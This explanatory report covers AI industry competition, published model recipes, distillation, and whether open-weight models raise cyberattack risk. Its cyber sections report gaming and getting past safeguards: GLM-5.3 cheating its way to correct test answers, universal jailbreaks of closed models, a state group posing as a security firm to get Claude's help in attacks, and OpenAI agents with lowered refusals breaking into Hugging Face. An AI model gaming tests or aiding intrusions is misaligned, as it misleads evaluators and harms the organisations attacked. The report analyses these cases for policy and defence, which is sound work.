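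(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.5, and five firms need at least 0.8. Fifty firms need at least 0.98, so each would have to value next period's profit almost as much as today's.

A pact to slow AI development could be more fragile than a price cartel, whose members can punish a cheat later. If recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one, the other companies could not punish the cheat, so even two companies might not trust each other. Embedded evaluators would also help with this, because a company they caught cheating within days would have gained little.

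A pact to slow down is more practical when there are few developers, but it also looks more like a cartel. If two of fifty equal developers agreed to slow down, customers could turn to the other 48, so a court would have little reason to worry, but the pact would also do almost nothing for safety. Fideres estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for roughly 91% of usage. An agreement among their three owners would slow most of the market, which is what a judge would look for as proof of harm.

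A merger would avoid section 1, because a company can't conspire with itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman prefer this solution. Similarly, OpenAI's charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, and start assisting it. But two leading developers could merge only if the competition authorities allowed it. Felstead also warns that OpenAI's promise might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output once OpenAI settled terms with the other project.

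If the leading companies agreed to stop improving their models for four months, the best open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, would roughly catch up with them. A longer pause would require the trailing companies to join too. Each new member would make the agreement harder to keep and leave customers with fewer alternatives outside it.

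## What does publishing a model recipe give to others?

Developers a few months behind the frontier can get some of what they need from papers that other developers have published. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which described two models, V3 and R1, in unusual detail and released the weights of both. Goldstein and Salib argue that anyone can now reproduce V3 for about $5 million. Whether they are right depends on what the published recipe contains and what a team would still have to find elsewhere.

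### From the paper to a working model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a well-funded company nearly the whole architecture it would need to build its own V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek discloses that V3 has 61 layers and that most of them have 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one expert that every token uses. The report also gives the training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at every stage of the run.

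These choices are worth a lot of money. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the computation needed for training depends mostly on the number in use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta's model took 11 times as many chip-hours and uses 11 times as many weights per token, since it uses all 405 billion. The two ratios match partly by luck, because the companies used different chips and number formats. But most of the saving probably comes from the architecture, which the published recipe gives to readers for free.

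DeepSeek discloses much less about its data. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, programming and languages than its predecessor, but DeepSeek did not publish the text, list its sources or give the proportions. The company in the example would have to collect and filter its own text, and training the same architecture on different text can produce quite different models.

A team following a published recipe must also do much of the engineering itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data between machines, used the rest for calculations, and wrote its own software to coordinate them. It released some of this software in February 2025, but a new team would still have to make it work on different hardware. Papers also rarely list the settings that ruined a training run or the early signs of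 trouble. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think that efficiency gains at frontier companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

At least one company, Moonshot, made good use of the recipe. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3. According to K2's technical report, the model has a design similar to V3's, with the same type of attention, layer width and expert size, but Moonshot raised the number of experts to 384 and the total number of weights to about a trillion. The recipe saved Moonshot a lot of experiments, but it did not turn a beginner into a frontier developer, because Moonshot already had chips, money and experienced staff.

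### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, data, and earlier research and experiments. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by using output from a model in its R1 series. The figure includes only $10,000 for that stage and nothing for creating the R1-series model.

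Some people doubted even the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated it from the size of the model and the amount of training text, and got about 2.5 million, about 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Anyone can check the model's size because the weights are public, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the amount of text.

A company that copies V3 can skip much of that research, but it would still have to run experiments of its own, as *Olmo 3* (2025) shows. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and code of its Olmo models as well as the weights. It puts the cost of training its 32-billion-weight model at $2.75 million, also at $2 an hour, and this figure too covers only applying a recipe that the team had already worked out. Even then, the team tried four learning rates in one stage, each on 256 chips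 for 36 hours, which comes to about $74,000. Another stage needed 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Goldstein and Salib's figure of $5 million is therefore too low for a copy of V3, although a copy should cost far less than DeepSeek spent developing the original.

### What the copies of R1 achieved

The recipe for R1 is simpler. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek turned V3's base model into one that reasons at length before answering. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics or programming, and a program checks which are correct. Each answer then gets a score

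A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so the questions have to be of a suitable difficulty. With this method an early version of R1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

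A competent team could program this from the description. But DeepSeek didn't release the questions, or the roughly 800,000 worked examples it used in a later stage. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) noted that DeepSeek had also withheld its training settings. A later version of the R1 paper gives many of the settings but not the data.

That version also puts the cost of R1's training at $294,000. The figure excludes trial runs on a smaller model and the roughly $5.6 million spent on V3's base model, from which R1 was trained. A team with only the two papers would have to pay the combined cost, but downloading the base model reduces that to about 5%.

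Many groups tried to reproduce R1's abilities in smaller models. The models in the table that learned from examples are DeepSeek's small versions and three that Zhang and colleagues describe. The model in the last row, from *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), used reinforcement learning in the style of R1's early version.

| Model | Billions of weights | What it learned from | AIME 2024 |
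|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 | Reinforcement learning and about 800,000 examples | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek's small version | 32 | The same 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| Light-R1 | 32 | About 76,000 examples from R1 | 73.0% |
| AM | 32 | 1.4 million examples, many from R1 | 72.7% |
| LIMO | 32 | 817 examples from people and several models | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's smaller version | 7 | The same 800,000 examples | 55.5% |
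| Best copy of the early version | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |

Within about 100 days, outsiders had matched DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight model on a competition with only 30 questions, where a gap of 0.4 points is meaningless. But they relied on two finished products, the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models and R1's answers, and none of them trained a model the size of V3. Of the two smallest models, the one that learned from R1's answers scored 12 points higher than the one that used only the published method, which gives a rough idea of how much those answers helped.

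Zhang and colleagues add that only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data. Some of the other scores may be too high. This is less worrying because Light-R1 matched DeepSeek even with that check.

### Kimi K3

In 2026 a developer can release much more than DeepSeek did at first. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, with 16 of its 896 experts active at a time. Moonshot admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index.

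*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that Moonshot disclosed neither the training data nor the training methods at launch. Moonshot later released the weights and a technical report. It also released fast attention code, a library for communication between experts, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). An independent set of notes on Hugging Face, titled *Kimi K3*, counts six code repositories. One holds the platform of isolated virtual machines in which K3 practised using software during reinforcement learning. Such a platform takes skilled engineers a long time to build, so another developer may learn more from it than from another description of the architecture. Neither The Decoder nor the Hugging Face notes list the training data among the releases.

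K3 may also make recipes easier to use. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising chip software late in development. It also claims that K3 read more than 20 astrophysics papers and reproduced their results in about two hours, work that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. If these claims by K3's own developer hold up, a team will need fewer skilled engineers to turn a paper into a model, but just as many chips.

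### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Recipes are one reason why a given level of capability gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown combine better methods and cheaper chips in one formula:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computation, fₕ converts that money into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys more performance, so the developer that spends the most can reach a higher level than before.

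Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If efficiency triples every year, a run that reaches the same performance two years from now would cost $100 million / 9, or about $11 million. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, it would cost $100 million / 36, or about $2.8 million.

Published estimates don't settle which rate is closer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition halves every nine months, and that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every two years. Moonshot claims that it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 a year earlier.

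| Assumed improvement | Factor per year | Cost of the $100 million run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed computation halves every 14 months | 1.8 | $30 million |
| Moonshot's claim for K3 | 2.5 | $16 million |
| Needed computation halves every 8 months | 2.8 | $12.5 million |
| Efficiency triples every year | 3.0 | $11 million |
| Needed computation halves every 9 months and chips improve too | 3.6 | $8 million |
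| Needed computation halves every 5 months | 5.3 | $3.6 million |
| Efficiency rises sixfold every year | 6.0 | $2.8 million |

At the slow end, only a large company could afford the run two years later, while at the fast end a well-funded start-up could pay for it out of its first investment round. The rate may also differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, small developers have gained less than these averages suggest.

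If efficiency triples each year, a follower with $11 million can after two years match what the leader originally achieved with $100 million, but the leader improves too. If the leader keeps spending $100 million, it gets the equivalent of nine times as much computation. Under the illustrative power law used earlier, in which errors are proportional to C⁻⁰·¹, it makes 20% fewer errors than before, or 32% fewer if it also spends five times as much.

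Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to develop a dangerous capability, and that others will get it later. Watching the leaders therefore gives a government some warning, but only for a while. A leader can also use its better model for defence, for example to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in fields where attack is much easier than defence, and Pilz and colleagues suggest biology may be one.

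The basic version of their model assumes that everyone benefits equally from each improvement, which depends largely on publication. Suppose efficiency at the frontier triples every year, but the leaders keep some methods secret and everyone else's efficiency only doubles. After two years, the follower then needs $25 million instead of $11 million. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers now publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

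### Distillation needs no publication

Other developers can still learn a lot from a developer that publishes nothing, by using its service. To distil a model, another developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the wrong ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. This takes little compute because a good answer shows every step. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a correct answer by trial and error, and then it learns only that the answer was correct.

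DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text that V3 trained on. After training on these examples, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers works well only if the model being trained is already capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied its confident style but became little more accurate. By 2025 the models being trained this way were much stronger, and they could also be trained on the full reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 displayed. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

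OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a partial response, DeepSeek's Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pretraining. V3 may therefore have learned from ChatGPT's answers by accident. The denial covers only the base model's pretraining, not the models DeepSeek has built since.

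In February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Only Anthropic can see the account records, so outsiders can't check these counts or who was behind the accounts.

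In the experiments with R1, Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's small model with 76,000 examples, so even 150,000 good exchanges could teach a strong base model a particular skill. We can't tell from this result how much of V3 or K3 came from Claude. Both companies have also published original methods that rivals can test.

In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Amodei claimed that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. He named no companies this time and gave no figures. A lag of a few months fits Epoch AI's measurements, but published recipes and good Chinese research could also explain it.

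Other American companies were more relaxed about distillation. Well over a hundred signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defends distillation as a normal way to improve and test models and objects only to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI signed despite its complaint about DeepSeek, so the dispute seems to be more about whose permission a follower needs than about the technique itself.

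### Recipes create developers, weights reach everyone

To train a similar model from DeepSeek's V3 paper, a criminal would still need the equivalent of 2,048 chips for about two months, trillions of tokens of text, and engineers who can keep the training run going. Hardly any criminals have all this, and any who did would find it much easier to download V3. So for large models, a published recipe raises the risk of misuse mainly by helping more developers train such models, since some of those developers may release the weights.

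How much a published recipe adds to the risk of misuse depends on whether the developers who can use it release their models. Suppose each developer that can build a certain dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. With three such developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten, it is 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a closely related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the least cautious member decides for everyone. If all ten developers keep their weights closed, the recipe gives criminals very little except more companies whose security they might try to breach.

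A misuser with released weights can skip these steps and start on the day of the release. The model's size is only a modest obstacle. If K3's weights take about four bits each, the files total roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run them. Renting 64 chips at the $2 an hour each that DeepSeek assumed would cost $128 an hour, and newer chips cost more. Many misusers would instead use a hosting company, which could at least monitor them. But open models can also be distilled into smaller ones, and DeepSeek released models distilled from R1's reasoning, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion weights and runs on a laptop.

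A recipe is also more useful to someone who already has the weights. With V3's base model and R1's training method, a group could teach the model a new skill for a few hundred thousand dollars, or much less with a smaller model.

Small specialised models are an exception, because they cost so little to train that publishing the recipe spreads them almost as widely as publishing the weights. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. At V3's price per operation, that would cost about $170. Even if the true figure is 50 times higher, anyone with the data and some skill could afford it.

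### Should developers publish less?

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness, including about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expected more openness to have mostly good short-term effects, because useful technology would spread faster and cost less. His main worry was about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. If they have shared their science and code, the leader will have only a small lead and may be unable to pause for extra safety work without losing the race. This concern matches the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

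Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI and lets outsiders help with safety, so Bostrom didn't conclude that secrecy is better. He thought whether openness is better overall might depend on whose welfare counts, because people alive today gain more from faster progress, while future generations gain more from a safe outcome, even if it comes later. He considered openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly good for both groups.

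*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, whether defenders can find a remedy, and how easily they can spread it. In computer security, researchers often publish a flaw because the software's maker can then fix it for everybody. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. For example, a software update can't stop people from believing a convincing fake.

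By these criteria, the recipe for a large model looks fairly safe to publish because few attackers can use it. The weights look riskier to publish because using them takes so little ability. Both judgements could change. A recipe takes less ability to use when training is cheaper and AI systems can write the software, and releasing weights adds little risk if a similar model is already free to download.

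This comparison can miss some benefits of open science. Outsiders could test R1's method because DeepSeek published it, and Zhang and colleagues could compare nine sets of training examples because most of the teams shared theirs. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, after peer review, DeepSeek added the cost figures and the account of OpenAI's answers in its training data. Without these additions, the public argument about both would have rested on rumours. Microsoft argues in its letter that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. Those arguments are mainly about weights, but a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves badly often also needs the training data and intermediate versions, which few developers release.

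Secrecy may not achieve much either. Employees change companies, customers distil models, and rivals make the same discoveries independently. If a competitor would find a method within six months, keeping it secret delays its spread by six months at most. Pilz and colleagues think such a delay can be valuable if the leading developer tells the government what its model can do and others use the time to prepare. If nobody uses the time, the same dangerous capability spreads half a year later, and outside researchers have had less chance to study it.

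## Do open models make cyberattacks more likely?

A head start of a few months can help defenders a lot, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Publishing a model's weights shortens that head start and leaves the developer unable to see who uses the model or for what. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open models therefore let a wider range of people automate attacks. Yet most of the attacks on record involved closed models, and in the best-known case of 2026 the victim used an open model to defend itself.

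### What a developer can do about an attacker

Suppose a criminal tries to use a closed model to break into a company's network. The model may refuse to help. If it doesn't, a separate program may screen the requests and answers and block those that look like an attack. The developer's staff can also look for suspicious patterns across conversations, such as one account probing hundreds of networks. They can then ban the account, warn the victims and call the police.

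If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own machines, the only safeguard left is the model's refusals, which people can remove cheaply. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect the copies that Z.ai runs, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. If a criminal rents an open model from a hosting company, the host can monitor and ban him, but he can move to another host.

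Safeguards on closed models fail too. When the non-profit Far.ai tested two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's refusals on almost any subject. But xAI and Google can repair those models once they know about a jailbreak.

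Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web also describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, another non-profit. SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability, though the comparison with Opus is less certain for hacking because that benchmark was unfinished.

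### How far behind are open models at hacking?

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to perform best.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The 18 easiest were for technical people without security experience, and the eight hardest were for experts with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about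 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

AISI then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. The table also includes results from Anthropic and from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
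| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, browser exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Just under 5 months |

AISI puts open models' lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits the best open model better than open models in general. On the company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is more than seven months.

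The simulated networks also have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that does well on them might do worse against a well-guarded bank. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. However, it made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would also match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026, but at least one soon came close. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's maker never allowed. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI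 debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in the Chrome browser and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a close result on one benchmark doesn't show that the models are equally capable. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, according to Fasano and colleagues. In joint exploit tests by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

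Open models may also be getting better at long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found the model strongest on bounded technical tasks. By October, Irregular had recorded some successes for GLM-5.3 in attacks with several stages, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). As that title suggests, a model can reach correct answers by cheating, so not every correct answer in such tests is evidence of skill.

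Price may matter as much as the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a 45th as much. If V4-Pro succeeded only a tenth as often as Opus on a harder task, with the same price ratio per attempt, each success would still cost less than a quarter as much as with Opus. A criminal who can try thousands of targets and doesn't mind which ones he gets into may therefore prefer the worse model.

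### What attackers have used so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

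Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days it traced and banned the accounts and told the victims and authorities. Closed weights and refusal training did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic could see it and cut it off because the attack ran on a service it controlled.

A similar group could now run GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, where no developer would notice the attack, though the victims still might. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.5, which is newer than any Claude model the spies could have used. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use of such models could change the whole business of cybercrime. In Saxe's account, most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, and agents could help them with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's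 network.

So far there is little public evidence on whether open models make cyberattacks more likely. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September 2026 by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, finds that most documented criminal activity with AI has used closed models. Its examples are a Google report on criminals who were preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw, an Anthropic report on malware and stolen passwords, and an OpenAI report on a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

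All three reports come from companies that run closed models. They keep records of how customers use the models, employ people to search those records, and publish some of what they find. Nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If developers caught and reported 30 of the attacks with closed models, and investigators identified and reported two of the attacks with open models, 94% of the publicly reported attacks would involve closed models even though criminals used both equally.

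The record shows that some criminals use closed models despite the monitoring, probably because these are more capable or more convenient. We can't tell from it how many criminals have already switched to open models, and it mostly covers a period when open models were further behind.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker could have been either a closed model with defeated safeguards or an open one. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure how well they could hack. If a criminal had carried out the attack with downloaded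 weights, Hugging Face might never have learned which model was used.

Open weights did play a part in the defence. Hugging Face first tried to use frontier models through commercial services as agents to read the log and reconstruct what had happened. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. None of the data or stolen passwords in the log left its systems.

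The Chinese spies had got help from Claude by posing as defenders, and Hugging Face, a real defender, looked like an attacker. Both mistakes happened because the text of a request often doesn't show who is asking or why. Stricter refusals would stop more attackers but also turn away more defenders. A developer can reduce both mistakes by checking in advance who its customers are. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face and SANS, which trains security staff, both advise defenders to prepare, before any incident, a capable model they can run themselves.

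Hugging Face is an unusual victim, though. It has many AI engineers and its own computing power, and since its business is hosting open models, it has an interest in telling this story. A hospital with two IT staff couldn't have set up GLM-5.2 over a weekend. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument works best if somebody packages such a system for hospitals to buy, which open weights would make easier and cheaper.

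### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also let selected defenders use a new model before anyone else. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic offered the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though they may not all have been fixed.

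Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners examined the model during that time, and contrasts this with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Testers can find some flaws in two weeks, but thousands of companies can rarely repair their systems that quickly.

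Restricted access leaves out many people with good reasons to want it. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Much of the world's software depends on code maintained by volunteers, who are less likely than a large bank to be invited to use a restricted model. Foreign defenders can also lose access because of US government decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access to it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a narrow group increasingly decides who may use such models, on terms that outsiders can't see.

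People without access still benefit when others repair software they share. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in a web browser, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But these repairs don't help people without access protect software that only they use, or a badly configured server. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities. Rival developers that agreed on whom to exclude might also face the same antitrust risk as a joint pause.

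### Can defenders patch in time?

Whether a head start helps defenders depends on how long repairs take compared with how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Somebody has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. Suppose an equally capable open model arrives four months after the closed one. If repairs take three months, the flaw is fixed before attackers can use the open model to exploit it. If repairs take a year, attackers have eight months to exploit it.

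Users don't all install a patch at once, so it makes sense to ask how many are still exposed when the open model arrives. Suppose that finding the flaw and writing the patch takes two months, and that half of the remaining machines install it in each period h. With a lag of L months, the share still unpatched is

2^(−(L − 2)/h)

The table gives this share for three kinds of system. The installation times are invented for illustration.

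| Time for half the machines to install a patch | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (a browser that updates itself) | 0.2% | Almost none | Almost none |
| One month (a well-run company server) | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
| One year (a neglected device) | 89% | 75% | 63% |

The lag matters most for company servers, in the middle row. Its fall from ten months to four raises the share of servers exposed from almost nothing to a quarter. It matters less for browsers that update themselves, which are safe after four months, and for neglected devices, most of which are still open to attack after ten. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* worries most about equipment like that in the bottom row, such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which owners often forget they have and seldom patch.

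A patch can help attackers for a while by revealing where the flaw was. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. So a programme that finds 10,000 flaws protects people who install patches quickly, but it can leave those who install them slowly worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. Chmura expects attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for similar reasons.

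Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access to Mythos no longer matters much because open models have caught up. This seems too strong. Defenders had Mythos Preview for almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared, which by the rough calculation above is long enough to protect most well-run systems. But a developer can give defenders this head start with each new model only if open models stay behind. If a leading developer published its best weights immediately, attackers and defenders would start looking for the same flaws on the same day, and defenders would still have to write and install patches.

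### How much risk does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release differs a lot between kinds of attacker.

The added risk seems small for ordinary online fraud. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested 14 language models on long tasks that imitate the steps of real crimes and found that the models gave little practical help with fraud. "Uncensored" open models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards. OpenAI's report from Cambodia confirms that scammers use ChatGPT, but they have also run scams without it.

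The best state hackers probably gain little new ability from open models. They already have skilled staff and their own tools, and they can use closed models under false names. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, without using such models, researchers can already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds. Open weights mainly offer these hackers secrecy and lower costs.

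That leaves criminals who can run an agent but can't build exploits themselves or afford to hire people who can. GLM-5.3 may help them a good deal. In one of Anthropic's tests, it took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Even a 4% success rate could be useful to attackers, because they can choose their targets and try again. An American expert who can do the same thing is expensive and might refuse.

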